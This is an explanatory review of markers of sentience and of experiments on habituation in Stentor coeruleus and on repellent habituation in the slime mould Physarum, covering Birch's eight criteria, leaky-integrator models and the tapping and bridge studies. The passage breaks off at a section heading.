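# Habituation, avoidance and learning in single-celled organisms and plants, and what they show about markers of sentience

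## Markers of sentience and the organisms that test them

*Stentor coeruleus* is a single-celled organism that lives in ponds. It is trumpet-shaped and large enough to see with the naked eye, according to *No Brain Required* (2026), a news article from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). When jolted, the cell contracts into a compact shape, which Rajan, Chudinov and Marshall (2023) describe as an apparent escape response from predators in the water. If the same light tap is repeated, the cell contracts less and less often. It can still contract, however. *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* (Rajan, Makushok and colleagues, 2023) reports that a cell that has stopped responding to one level of force still responds to a stronger one.

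Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus that is not due to fatigue or dulled sensors. For example, a dog that startles at the first bangs from a building site will sleep through them once it has heard enough. *Stentor* habituates too, although it has no brain or neurons.

Single-celled organisms, slime moulds and plants have no neurons, yet experimenters have reported that some of them habituate, that some single cells escalate their responses when an irritation continues, and that a few of these organisms learn by association. These reports matter for research on animal sentience because researchers who want to know whether a crab or an octopus can feel pain have to rely partly on its behaviour, including learning and avoidance.

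### Sentience, pain and nociception

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch adopts this narrow sense in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He separates sentience from consciousness in general, since a being could in principle have experiences that felt neither good nor bad. He also separates it from intelligence and from having a lasting self. A sentient creature need not be able to think about its feelings.

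Pain is the example that matters most for animal welfare, and it is easy to confuse with nociception, the detection of and response to damaging stimuli, with or without felt pain. When a person touches a hot stove, the hand starts to pull back by reflex before the pain arrives, so the pain does not cause the withdrawal. In a 2013 experiment by Hague and colleagues, severed octopus arms pulled away from pinches, fresh water and acetic acid, but not from gentle touch or seawater. The arms responded differently to harmful and harmless stimuli with no connection to the brain.

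Some authors define nociception more narrowly, as something only a nervous system can do, using specialised receptors called nociceptors. On that definition, no single-celled organism or plant could have it. On the wider definition, a single cell that contracts when a chemical irritates it has nociception, but whether it feels anything remains open. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (2022), a review of the debate over pain in fish, argues that nociceptors are necessary but not sufficient for pain, and that many other supposed signs of sentience are not sufficient either.

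### What a marker is

Nobody can directly observe another creature's feelings. People can report theirs, but for other animals researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as similarities to the human brain. Other mammals share with humans the neocortex, the layered outer part of the brain with the closest known link to experience, and birds have a structure with similar connections. The comparison is harder with fish and fails with invertebrates, whose ancestors split from ours more than 500 million years ago. But a very different brain does not rule out feelings, just as an octopus can see with an eye very different from a human's.

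Researchers look for markers of sentience, which are observable traits that they judge to make it more likely that an organism is sentient, though the increase may be small. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022), in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*, compare nociceptors with eyes. Having nociceptors makes it somewhat more likely that an animal can feel pain, just as having eyes makes it somewhat more likely that an animal has conscious vision.

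How far a marker should move anyone depends on two quantities: how often sentient beings show the trait, and how often beings that are not sentient show it as well. The strength of the evidence is the ratio between them,

P(trait | sentient) ÷ P(trait | not sentient).

Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks a certain animal is 20% likely to be sentient, and that 90% of sentient beings show some trait but only 10% of non-sentient beings do. The ratio of these two rates is 9, and finding the trait in the animal should raise the person's estimate to about 69%. If half of all non-sentient beings turn out to show the trait, the ratio drops to 1.8, and the same finding should raise the estimate only to about 31%. A false positive occurs when something that is not sentient satisfies a marker, and each newly discovered kind of false positive lowers the ratio.

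### The eight criteria

The best-known recent list of markers comes from *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021), which the UK government commissioned from the London School of Economics. The review drew on more than 300 studies of octopuses, crabs and their relatives. Birch and colleagues started from a list that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics drew up in 1991 with vertebrates in mind, but found parts of it too easy to satisfy. One item was an animal's unwillingness to undergo a painful procedure a second time. Sensitisation, a general rise in responsiveness after a strong stimulus, can produce that unwillingness without any learned link between two events, and it occurs in jellyfish and sea anemones, which have no central nervous system.

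Their own list has eight criteria:

1. Nociceptors: the animal has receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. Integrative brain regions: parts of its brain can combine information from different senses.
3. Connections between the two: neural pathways run from the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Responses altered by anaesthetics or analgesics: compounds that act on the nervous system change how the animal reacts to harm, in a way that fits the idea that they dull pain or distress. The compounds may be the animal's own neurotransmitters or drugs that an experimenter gives it.
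5. Motivational trade-offs: the animal weighs a harmful or threatening stimulus against a possible reward, and does so flexibly enough to suggest that a central process compares the two on one scale of value.
6. Flexible self-protection: it tends, guards, grooms or rubs a wound, in a way that probably involves representing where on the body the harm is.
7. Associative learning: it comes to link harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or it learns new ways of avoiding harm through reinforcement. Habituation and sensitisation are not enough.
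8. Valuing analgesics when injured: the injured animal learns to give itself a painkiller or anaesthetic, learns to prefer a place where it can get one, or puts getting one ahead of other needs such as food.

Birch and colleagues did not regard any of these criteria as proof. They treated evidence that an animal values analgesics as especially strong and evidence that it has nociceptors as weak, and they graded the overall case by how many criteria the animal met with high confidence. The government acted on the review the day it came out, confirming that it would extend its animal sentience bill to all cephalopods and decapod crustaceans (LSE, *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings*, 2021).

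An organism without neurons cannot meet the criteria on nociceptors, brain regions and the connections between them. The nociceptor criterion excludes harm-detecting molecules in such organisms because it relies on a standard definition of a nociceptor as a receptor of the peripheral nervous system. The criterion on anaesthetics and analgesics also mentions the nervous system, although an experimenter can give a plant an anaesthetic and observe the effect. The remaining four criteria were meant to describe behaviour that a simple system could not produce. For a trade-off, for instance, it is not enough for one stimulus to block a reflex to another, because sea anemones can do that.

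The criterion on associative learning excludes habituation. A *Stentor* that stops contracting at repeated taps does not meet the criterion by doing so, and neither does a dog that gets used to building noise. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, did include habituation in a survey of features that might bear on whether invertebrates are sentient. But Schukraft, in *Features relevant to invertebrate sentience, part 3*, concluded that it provides little evidence of sentience, partly because biologists have observed it in some plants and single-celled organisms, and partly because it happens automatically and unconsciously in humans.

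Birch and colleagues also checked that their criteria were neither too strict nor too lenient. Well-studied mammals such as laboratory rats satisfy all eight, while jellyfish and sea anemones do not convincingly satisfy any. There were a few reports of associative learning in sea anemones, but none gave Birch and colleagues more than medium confidence. The check is sensible, but jellyfish and sea anemones both have nerve cells. Organisms without nerve cells are a harder test of whether the criteria are too lenient.

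### The organisms

*Stentor* is a genus of ciliates, single-celled organisms with rows of tiny beating hairs called cilia. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell Eukaryote*, describe *Stentor roeseli* as colourless, trumpet-shaped and usually stationary. It fixes itself to bits of decaying algae with a holdfast of mucus, and the cilia around its wide end create a whirlpool that draws food to its mouth. Its prey includes rotifers, tiny animals with about a thousand cells and a nervous system. *Stentor coeruleus*, the species in the tapping experiments, has a similar body but strongly prefers to move about, and it readily swims off when disturbed. This difference has mattered because experimenters once tested a claim about *S. roeseli* on *S. coeruleus*.

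A ciliate's membrane contains ion channels, some of which open under pressure, and these channels produce electrical pulses much like those in neurons. But a ciliate is a single cell, so it has no network of cells passing such signals to one another.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* spends part of its life as a plasmodium, a single cell with many nuclei inside one membrane. The plasmodium is yellow, spreads out in a network of veins, and can grow large enough to cover a dish. It creeps towards food as the fluid inside it flows back and forth, and it leaves a trail of slime. It tends to avoid ground that already carries the trail unless there is nowhere new to go. Schukraft treats this as a kind of spatial memory outside the body. Descriptions of behaviour can mislead here, since "remembers where it has been" fits the slime mould and a foraging bee equally well, although the two do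 it by very different means.

*Mimosa pudica*, the sensitive plant, is a small legume from the American tropics. When something touches or shakes it, its leaflets fold together within seconds, and a hard enough knock makes the whole leaf droop. This happens because cells in the joints at the base of the leaflets and leaf stalks lose water and go slack. The leaves open again some minutes later. Because the response is fast and visible, experimenters can repeat the same disturbance many times and record whether the leaves still close, much as they do with *Stentor*.

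The garden pea, *Pisum sativum*, is also a legume, but it has no such rapid movement. Its seedlings bend towards light as they grow, so an experimenter has to wait to see which way a pea grows in response. The best-known claim that a plant can learn by association is about the pea. In this kind of learning, the response to one stimulus changes because that stimulus was paired with another stimulus or with an outcome.

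### The test

Single-celled organisms and plants can be used to test markers of sentience. If an organism that is widely thought not to feel satisfies a marker, either the marker is weak evidence of sentience or the organism does feel.

Researchers already reason this way about other systems. Crump and colleagues wrote that criteria "are not well-motivated" if animals unlikely to be sentient, such as jellyfish and sea anemones, can satisfy them. A rat's spinal cord, cut off from the brain, can still learn to associate one stimulus with another when shocks are involved, and Schukraft infers that this sort of learning alone may not be much evidence of felt experience. In both cases, the researchers question the marker rather than the assumption that the system is probably not sentient. That is reasonable for a severed spinal cord but a little hasty for jellyfish. Crump and colleagues doubt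 that jellyfish are sentient because jellyfish have no central nervous system, and someone who doubts that feeling requires one will say that the argument assumes its conclusion.

Birch uses two categories for uncertain cases of sentience. A "sentience candidate" is a system for which the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers could not responsibly ignore. An "investigation priority" does not meet that standard, but further research might plausibly show that it does. He places insects in the first category, nematode worms and spiders in the second, and plants and single-celled organisms in neither. He does not claim to have ruled out sentience in plants or cells. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that no theory of sentience decisively excludes it in bacteria, but that there is no positive evidence to act on. Biopsychists,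 by contrast, believe that all living things, and only living things, are sentient. Birch discusses their view among the radical alternatives to more common views of the mind.

A marker of sentience is by definition positive evidence for it, so if the single-celled *Stentor* satisfies a marker, the case for its sentience cannot be dismissed for lack of positive evidence. Anyone who counts the trait as evidence in a crab but not in *Stentor* has to explain why. Possible explanations, such as that a trait can be stronger evidence in an animal with a brain, need supporting arguments.

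An organism can test a marker of sentience only if it satisfies that marker, and whether it does is often disputed. Loose language makes the dispute worse. Birch (2023), in *Disentangling sentience from developmental plasticity*, points out that the flexible way plants grow tempts people to speak of their "decisions" and "choices". He argues that plants should be held to the same standard as animals, whose flexible development nobody treats as a sign of sentience. Claims about simpler abilities, such as habituation, need an equally strict standard, because a *Stentor* that no longer contracts when tapped may have habituated or may only be tired.

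## Habituation, and how Stentor coeruleus shows it

A *Stentor* can feed only while it is stretched out. It contracts in a few milliseconds but takes about a minute to stretch out again. Pond water is rarely still, so a cell that contracted at every ripple would catch little food. *Habituation as optimal filtering* (Gershman, 2024) treats habituation as a solution to this problem. A single jolt might come from turbulence or from a predator, but the longer a run of mild jolts continues, the more likely it is that there is no threat.

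That explains why habituation would be useful to a *Stentor*, but it does not show that the cell habituates. Fatigue or dulled sensors can also make a response decline, so researchers look for a more detailed pattern to rule them out.

### The ten hallmarks

Thompson and Spencer published the classic description of habituation in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues revised it in 2009. The revised description has ten characteristics, or hallmarks. Smart, Shvartsman and Mönnigmann (2026), in *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales*, turn most of them into mathematical conditions. In plain words, they are:

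1. Decline: repeating a stimulus produces a smaller and smaller response, down to a steady level.
2. Spontaneous recovery: the response returns, at least partly, once the stimulus stops.
3. Potentiation of habituation: after the response has recovered, a second series of stimuli makes it fall faster or further than the first series did.
4. Frequency sensitivity: more frequent stimuli make the response fall faster or further, and it also recovers faster afterwards.
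5. Intensity sensitivity: weaker stimuli make the response fall faster or further, and very strong ones may not reduce it at all.
6. Hidden accumulation: stimuli that arrive after the response has levelled off still have an effect, such as delaying recovery.
7. Stimulus specificity: habituation to one stimulus leaves the response to others intact.
8. Dishabituation: the response to the old stimulus returns after a different stimulus, usually a strong one.
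9. Habituation of dishabituation: the different stimulus restores the response less and less when it is repeated.
10. Long-term habituation: some effects last for hours, days or weeks.

Smart and colleagues regard only the first two as necessary, so an organism can habituate without showing the whole list. They also warn that the verbal descriptions, such as "faster or further", allow more than one mathematical reading. Two laboratories can both report potentiation and mean different things by it, which has caused trouble in research on *Stentor*.

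### Telling habituation from fatigue and dulled sensors

A fatigued cell can no longer produce the response. In sensory adaptation, the cell could still respond, but its sensor has become less sensitive to the stimulus. Three of the hallmarks help rule out these explanations, some better than others.

Spontaneous recovery is the weakest control, because tired muscles and dulled sensors also recover with rest. It mainly shows that the stimulus has not damaged the cell. *Optogenetically induced cellular habituation in non-neuronal cells* therefore seems to give reversibility too much weight in treating it as the condition that distinguishes habituation from fatigue.

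Stimulus specificity is more informative. If a cell ignores a tap but contracts in response to another stimulus, its contractile machinery still works, which counts against fatigue. It may not count against sensory adaptation, because the second stimulus might act through a different sensor, or be a harder tap that even a dulled sensor could detect. The most informative comparison therefore uses two stimuli of similar strength that act through the same sensor.

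Dishabituation is stronger evidence against fatigue because the test stimulus stays the same. A cell that has stopped responding to a tap receives a different stimulus, then responds to the original tap again. If the cell were only fatigued, the extra stimulus should not restore its response. However, sensitisation could produce the same result if the extra stimulus made the cell more responsive to everything.

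The effects of tap intensity and frequency also help rule out fatigue. Strong taps cause more contractions than weak ones, so fatigue should make the response decline faster under strong taps. In *Stentor*, it declines more slowly, and very strong taps may prevent the decline.

### The leaky integrator

The simplest model of habituation is a leaky integrator, which Staddon applied to habituation in the 1990s. It works like a bucket with a hole in it. Each tap pours in some water, and water leaks out all the time. The water level is the memory of recent taps, and the higher it is, the weaker the response. In symbols:

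x(next) = a·x + b·u

response = u − x

Here x is the memory, and u is 1 when a tap arrives and 0 otherwise. A fraction a of the memory carries over from each step to the next, and each tap adds b to it.

Suppose a = 0.8, b = 0.15 and the memory starts at zero. The first tap gets a response of 1 and raises the memory to 0.15, so the second tap gets a response of 0.85. The next two responses are 0.73 and 0.63, and later ones fall towards 0.25. They level off there because, once the memory reaches 0.75, the leak removes as much as each tap adds. If the taps stop for ten steps, the memory drains to about 0.08, and the next tap gets a response of about 0.92. These two lines of arithmetic therefore produce both necessary hallmarks of habituation, a declining response to repeated taps and recovery after a rest.

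When there is no tap, u − x is negative, but a cell cannot contract by a negative amount, so the model also needs a rule that counts the response as zero. Smart and colleagues prove that some rule of this kind is necessary. In a purely linear system, the response to two series of taps together is the sum of the responses to each series alone, so earlier taps could reduce the response to later ones only if the response could go below zero.

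Smart and colleagues also distinguish habituation from what engineers call perfect adaptation, in which a system's output returns to a fixed level after its input rises and stays high. A system can show either one without the other. The leaky integrator above habituates, but under a constant input of 1 its response settles at 0.25 instead of returning to zero. Some other systems adapt perfectly to a constant input, but their peak responses to repeated pulses do not steadily shrink.

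A single leaky integrator reproduces only half of frequency sensitivity. If the taps come at every third step instead of every step, the response falls only to about 0.80, so more frequent taps cause more habituation. But frequent taps also leave more in the memory, which takes longer to drain, so recovery is slower. According to the fourth hallmark, it should be faster.

Connecting two integrators in series solves this problem. The first has a fast leak and passes its reduced response to the second, which has a slow leak. When taps are frequent, the first integrator stays nearly full and passes on very little, so the second hardly fills and recovery is quick. When taps are infrequent, the first empties between taps and passes on more, so the second fills and takes a long time to drain.

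### Why potentiation may need a second memory

At first sight, a single integrator can also produce potentiation. The table compares the first series with a second series that starts after ten steps without a stimulus.

| Tap | First series | Second series |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Eventual level | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every response shown for the second series is lower than the corresponding one in the first. This meets Smart and colleagues' mathematical condition for potentiation, which they count among the hallmarks that a single integrator satisfies. But the responses are lower only because some memory was left over from the first series, not because the integrator has become quicker to habituate.

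In this model, the drop from one response to the next is always 0.2 × (response − 0.25), so a response of 0.85 is followed by a drop of 0.12 whether it occurs in the first series or the tenth. Ramdas and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative portrait of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, call the pattern in the table weak potentiation. They reserve strong potentiation for cases where the response changes at a different rate in the second series even when it starts from the same level. To habituate faster in this sense, the model would need a second memory that survives the rest period and changes a or b. If the first series had raised b from 0.15 to 0.18, for example, the first drop from a full response would be 0.18 instead of 0.15.

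Eckert and colleagues (2024) looked for molecular networks that could behave this way and found four, according to Pesheva's Harvard Medical School news article, *How Cells Habituate*. Each network has two forms of memory, one of which decays much faster. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* describes the core of their mechanism as a balance between activating and inhibiting molecules. *Engineering Basal Cognition* concerns gene circuits designed to habituate.

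Eckert and colleagues used computer models rather than live cells to show that ordinary biochemistry would be enough for habituation. Pesheva calls the result "compelling evidence" that single-celled creatures could habituate. Evidence that *Stentor* actually does so has to come from experiments on *Stentor*, which are much older.

### What tapping experiments found

In 1969, Wood published detailed measurements of how *Stentor coeruleus* responds to repeated mechanical stimuli. The cells habituated faster when the stimuli were weaker, and their responsiveness returned within an hour. When Wood gave them a second series of stimuli after a rest, their responsiveness started near its original level but declined more quickly than in the first series. Habituation depended on the number and pattern of stimuli rather than on how often the cell had contracted, which fatigue does not easily explain.

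Wood's curves showed a gradual decline, but they were averages over many cells, which can hide abrupt changes if each cell changes at a different time. To find out what individual cells do, Wallace Marshall's laboratory at UCSF built a device in which an electromagnet jolts a dish by a controlled amount. *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus* reports the results.

In one experiment, the group gave 31 cells a jolt every minute for 30 minutes. For 22 of the cells, they searched each record for the point where the contraction rate changed most, and in 20 the change was statistically significant. No cell showed a second significant change. A typical cell responded to most jolts for a while and then switched to ignoring most of them.

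This search could mislead, because records simulated from a gradual decline sometimes also appeared to contain a step. The group therefore checked when the switches happened. If a cell has the same chance of switching after every jolt, the switching times should follow a particular distribution. The observed times fitted that distribution well, while the simulated gradual decline fitted badly. With gentler jolts, the data were compatible with either a sudden switch or a gradual decline.

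The group then described each cell as being in one of two states, responsive or unresponsive. If P₁ and P₂ are the chances of contracting in these two states, p₁₂ is the chance of switching from responsive to unresponsive between jolts, and p₂₁ is the chance of switching back, the average response settles at

(P₂·p₁₂ + P₁·p₂₁) ÷ (p₁₂ + p₂₁).

During a series of jolts, p₂₁ was close to zero, so a cell that had switched off almost never switched back on. At the estimated rate, recovery would have taken hours. But when the group stopped the jolts for 15 minutes, 90% of the habituated cells became fully responsive again, so the chance of switching back on was about a hundred times higher during the pause.

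The group compared this to a watchdog timer, an engineering device that resets each time a signal arrives and triggers a new response if too long passes without one. Neither simple fatigue with recovery at a constant rate nor the two-state model with constant rates can explain this behavior. In *Learning sans neurons in a unicellular organism*, Marshall describes a model in which separate timescales account for a wide range of findings on *Stentor*. His laboratory is testing it with sequences of strong and weak stimuli. Other experiments have paired weak taps with strong ones to look for associative learning.

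When jolts arrived every 1.2 seconds instead of every minute, the cells stopped responding within two and a half minutes. This took less time but more jolts than at the slower rate, so the process that stops a cell from responding must continue between jolts. When the group left out a jolt after a regular series, none of the cells contracted at the moment it was due, so they gave no sign of anticipating it.

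### The case for two memories in Stentor

Wood's finding of potentiation left open whether the cells habituated faster in the second series only because they had not fully recovered from the first. Ramdas and colleagues tested this in a much larger experiment. A small electromagnetic piston tapped a dish of cells from below 60 times, then another 60 times after a rest. The taps were 1, 2 or 3 minutes apart and the rests lasted 1, 2, 3 or 5 hours, which made 12 conditions. With 100 cells in each condition and 120 taps per cell, the researchers recorded 144,000 responses. They counted only cells that stayed attached to the dish throughout.

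The researchers fitted a curve to each cell's chance of contracting in each series. With taps one minute apart and an hour's rest between series, this chance typically took about 11 taps to fall halfway in the first series, though the number varied from about 3 to 27. In the second series, it took 36% fewer taps. However, the cells had not fully recovered, as their starting response was only about 70% of the original.

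This recovery is much slower than the 15 minutes in Marshall's experiment. The Harvard cells had received twice as many taps, from a different device, and the sixth hallmark implies that extra taps can delay recovery. But neither experiment tested whether the extra taps caused the slower recovery.

Recovery after one hour also depended on the interval between taps. It was 70% after one-minute intervals, 47% after two-minute intervals and 33% after three-minute intervals. A chain of two leaky integrators reproduces this pattern, but a single one does not. The pattern is also hard to explain by fatigue, since cells with more time to rest between taps recovered more slowly afterwards. The response declined over about the same number of taps at all three intervals, so more frequent taps caused habituation in fewer minutes but not in fewer taps.

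To deal with incomplete recovery, Ramdas and colleagues plotted how fast each response was falling against its level at that moment, which they call a phase portrait. If the cells had only one memory, the plot for the second series should retrace part of the plot for the first, just as the second column of the table above follows the same rule as the first. The two plots differed in all 12 conditions. The researchers concluded that *Stentor* has a second, slower memory that affects how quickly the first one forms.

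The researchers also found almost no correlation between how fully a cell recovered and how much faster it habituated the second time. If one leftover memory caused both effects, the cells that had recovered least should have shown the most potentiation. Cells that habituated slowly in the first series sped up the most in the second, which the researchers took as a sign that the first process contributes to the second. This evidence is less convincing because they measured the speeding up as a ratio to the first series, and an unusually slow first series makes that ratio smaller even when nothing has changed.

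The journal eLife published the work as a preprint with the reviewers' comments. The first reviewer had long suspected that potentiation in *Stentor* was only incomplete recovery, and initially thought that these curves showed the same thing, but changed their mind after seeing the phase portraits. The reviewer also questioned one odd result, for two-minute taps and a one-hour rest, which the authors traced to the shape of one fitted curve. The second reviewer wanted a clearer explanation of how the analysis of potentiation led to its conclusions. In reply, the authors promised to be less definite about how potentiation decays.

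There are two other reasons for caution. The first is that most of the fitted curves start out flat, so a series appears to begin with almost no decline, whatever its starting level. If the second series starts lower than the first, the two phase portraits will differ at that point even if the cell has only one memory, so some of the difference comes from the method.

The second concerns an assumption that Ramdas and colleagues state themselves. Their argument works only if the response shows how full the memory is. Suppose instead that the integrator from the worked example controls a switch, so that the cell contracts whenever its memory is below 0.6 and ignores the tap otherwise. In the first series, it responds to eight taps and ignores the ninth. If it habituates fully and then rests for five steps, its memory drains to about 0.25, well below the threshold, so it looks completely recovered.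 But it now responds to only six taps before it stops, so it appears to learn faster the second time even though it has only one memory.

*Stentor* may be somewhat like this. With one-minute taps, the fitted curves for single cells were generally steep, consistent with the switches that Marshall's group saw. At longer intervals, the decline was more gradual and potentiation also appeared, so a simple switch is unlikely to explain everything. A second memory remains the better explanation, but a direct test would be more persuasive than another analysis of the same curves. Ramdas and colleagues propose interrupting a series of taps, restoring the response to its original level and then continuing. If the cells still habituated faster than before, they would have kept a memory that their response did not show.

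In Gershman's account of habituation, that memory might instead hold a reduced uncertainty about how threatening the situation is. His model tracks an estimate of the threat and the uncertainty of that estimate. After a rest, the response returns to its starting level but the uncertainty remains lower than it was originally, so the response falls faster in the next series. Gershman describes this as a single process, but it uses two quantities, and one of them can change without an immediate change in behaviour.

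### How the cell stores the change

A tap opens pressure-sensitive channels in *Stentor*, which produces a small electrical change called the receptor potential. If this is large enough, it triggers an action potential, a much larger electrical pulse. Calcium then flows into the cell and makes its contractile fibres shorten. Wood recorded these signals during habituation and found that the receptor potential shrank while the action potential stayed almost the same. The cell had as many channels as before, but they responded differently to voltage. He suggested that the cell might be attaching phosphate groups to the channels, a common way for cells to modify existing proteins.

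In *Molecular pathways for learning in the single-cell Stentor coeruleus*, Rajan, Albright and colleagues (2026) tested how the cell forms and loses this memory. They gave *Stentor* two drugs that block the production of new proteins, cycloheximide and puromycin. Such drugs tend to impair memory in animals, but they made *Stentor* habituate faster and keep the memory longer. Rajan and colleagues infer that the cell needs new proteins to recover from habituation but not to habituate. Recovery may involve replacing channels that habituation has switched off.

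The rest of the evidence suggests that calcium and phosphate groups are involved in habituation. Rajan and colleagues measured which proteins and genes changed during habituation and recovery, and the candidates included calcium-binding proteins and enzymes that add or remove phosphate groups. Drugs that block such enzymes impaired habituation, and extra calcium in the water improved it. One drug, KN-93, made habituation slower and less complete.

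UCSF's account of the work gives a central role to CaMKII, an enzyme that calcium activates and that neurons also use in learning. The evidence is less specific than the account suggests, because KN-93, which blocks CaMKII, also blocks certain calcium channels. Calcium may also hinder habituation as well as help it. The published abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *How a Brainless Organism Learns Using Neuron-Like Machinery*, reports that reducing one calcium-binding protein made habituation faster.

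Rajan and colleagues also found that when a habituated *Stentor* divides, its daughter cells can stay habituated. This would make sense if habituation changes channels spread over the cell's surface, since each daughter inherits part of that surface. Habituation could then be passed on without any change to the cell's genes.

### Learning or sensory adaptation?

If the memory consists of channels that no longer respond well to pressure, one could ask whether *Stentor* habituates or only has dulled sensors. A sensor can produce this kind of decline on its own. *Modelling the mechanoreceptor's dynamic behaviour* describes a simulated muscle sensor whose channels need time to recover after they open. When the researchers stretched it twice in the same way, the second stretch produced a smaller current because some channels were still recovering. They had not yet confirmed this in a real sensor,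 but the principle is simple, and few people would call such a decline learning.

The best reply comes from an experiment cited in *Single-cell analysis of habituation in Stentor coeruleus*, in which stimulating one part of a *Stentor* habituated the whole cell. If each channel lost sensitivity only through its own use, the untouched parts should have stayed as sensitive as before, so something must carry the effect across the cell. The drug results also suggest that enzymes inside the cell adjust the channels, and the two series of taps suggest that a trace of past stimulation outlasts the decline in response. Learning in animals can also involve changes in receptors, since neurons use CaMKII to alter the sensitivity of their surface receptors.

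In an animal, the sensor and the memory often belong to different cells, so a change in the sensor is a good reason to suspect sensory adaptation. But in a single-celled organism, the same channel may detect a tap and store the effect of earlier ones, so it is more useful to ask whether the channels wear out individually or the cell adjusts them according to its recent history. The evidence favours the second answer, so it is reasonable to call the process habituation. People who think no change in a sensor can count as learning will still call it sensory adaptation, and further measurements of the channels will not settle that disagreement.

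Better behavioural controls could still strengthen the case. Marshall's group in 2023 and Ramdas and colleagues used only mechanical jolts, so they did not test for dishabituation. They also did not compare two equally strong stimuli that act through the same channels, which would be a better test than a stronger tap.

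## Habituation to repellent substances in the slime mould Physarum

Research in Toulouse on the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* compared two stimuli, unlike the recent tapping experiments on *Stentor*. The stimuli were quinine and caffeine, bitter substances that the slime mould normally avoids. In *Habituation in non-neural organisms*, Boisseau, Vogel and Dussutour (2016) made each plasmodium cross one of these substances every day to reach food, and measured whether it hesitated less over the days.

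### The bridge experiment

Each plasmodium started on a disc of oat jelly 18 mm wide. An agar bridge 13 mm long led to a fresh disc, which the cell reached by extending a pseudopod, a tongue-like part of its body, along the bridge. The next day, the researchers moved the cell and its new food to a clean dish with another bridge and another disc. They first gave every cell a plain bridge, and the 410 that crossed it went on to the experiment.

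Of these, 200 were controls that crossed plain agar. Another 140 crossed agar with 4 millimolar (mM) quinine, and 70 crossed agar with 1 mM caffeine. At these concentrations the cells hesitated but still crossed. More quinine would have made them turn back, and they refused to cross caffeine at 2 mM or above. The experiment lasted nine days:

- Days 1 to 5: each cell crossed the same kind of bridge every day.
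- Day 6: trained cells met either their usual repellent or the other one. Half of the controls met a repellent for the first time, and the other half crossed plain agar again.
- Days 7 and 8: every cell crossed plain agar.
- Day 9: the trained cells and half of the controls met a repellent again.

A camera photographed the dishes every five minutes. The researchers recorded how long each cell took to touch the bridge, how long it then took to cross, and how broad its pseudopod was when it reached the food. On the first day, the two repellents had different effects:

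| Bridge on day 1 | Time before entering | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Plain agar | About 1 hour | About 1 hour |
| Quinine | 2.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Caffeine | Almost 5 hours | About the same as plain agar |

Cells on both repellents also sent out thin pseudopods, while the controls spread widely over the bridge.

Over the following days, the trained cells entered the bridges sooner and spread more broadly, and the quinine group roughly doubled its crossing speed. By day 6, the trained cells' pseudopods looked like those of controls on plain agar. Some aversion remained, since the quinine group still crossed a little more slowly than those controls and the caffeine group entered later. Controls that first met a repellent on day 6 hesitated strongly, so age and practice at crossing bridges do not explain the change.

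After two days on plain agar, the quinine group was as averse to quinine as it had been on day 1, but the caffeine group had regained only some of its aversion to caffeine. On day 9, the caffeine group still entered a caffeine bridge sooner than untrained cells did, and sooner than it had on day 1.

### What the cross-test rules out

On day 6, cells trained on quinine reacted to caffeine as if they had never encountered a repellent, and cells trained on caffeine reacted the same way to quinine. Reid's *Thoughts from the forest floor* (2023), a review of research on *Physarum*, concludes that this result ruled out fatigue and general sensory adaptation.

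Fatigue is an unlikely explanation because *Physarum* slows down in response to quinine, so a tired plasmodium would look more averse. The cross-test is more useful as evidence against sensory adaptation, because a cell that had lost all its chemical senses would have ignored both substances.

However, quinine and caffeine may act on different receptors, and each kind could lose sensitivity independently. Because training on one repellent did not carry over to the other, Boisseau and colleagues suspected that the change occurred in the primary sensors rather than at a central level. They suggested that the cell might make fewer receptors for the repellent, or that the receptors might become harder to activate. The cross-test therefore does not rule out the possibility that the sensor itself stores the memory, as it may in *Stentor*.

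### Passing the change to another cell

Genetically identical plasmodia can fuse into one when they meet. Vogel and Dussutour (2016), in *Direct transfer of learned behaviour via cell fusion in non-neural organisms*, used this to test whether a trained cell could pass its reduced aversion to an untrained one. Their repellent was 150 mM salt, and they first checked with 240 cells that it gave the same pattern as before. Untrained cells took about twice as long to cross salt as plain agar. The aversion disappeared after five days of training and returned after two days without salt.

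They then trained 2,190 cells on salt bridges and gave another 2,190 plain bridges. On day 6 they joined the cells in groups of two, three or four, in 19 different arrangements. An hour after contact, they checked that the cells had fused and offered the merged cell a salt bridge. They scored it with a habituation index:

index = (average time of untrained merged cells − time of this cell) ÷ average time of untrained merged cells

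On the index, a cell that crosses as slowly as the untrained ones scores 0, and one that takes half as long scores 0.5. Merged cells with at least one trained member crossed faster than those with none. The index rose with the share of trained members up to about 40%, then levelled off near 0.47, so a half-trained cell did about as well as a fully trained one. The pseudopod that first reached the food came from an untrained member 72% of the time, so the trained part was not simply leading the way.

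In a third experiment, Vogel and Dussutour let 500 cells fuse in pairs, separated them with a spatula after one hour or three, and tested each cell alone. Untrained cells that had been fused with a trained cell for one hour were as averse to salt as any other untrained cell, but those fused for three hours tolerated it as well as the trained cells. Untrained cells that were fused with each other and then separated stayed averse, so handling does not explain the result. Veins between the two cells became visible after about two hours, which suggests that the transfer requires something to flow from one cell to the other.

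Vogel and Dussutour argued that the levelling off rules out simple dilution of the response when the contents of the cells mix. It does rule out a response strictly proportional to the share of trained cells. But a substance, most obviously the salt itself, could still have its full effect at half its original concentration, and the index would level off in the same way.

### Salt inside the cell

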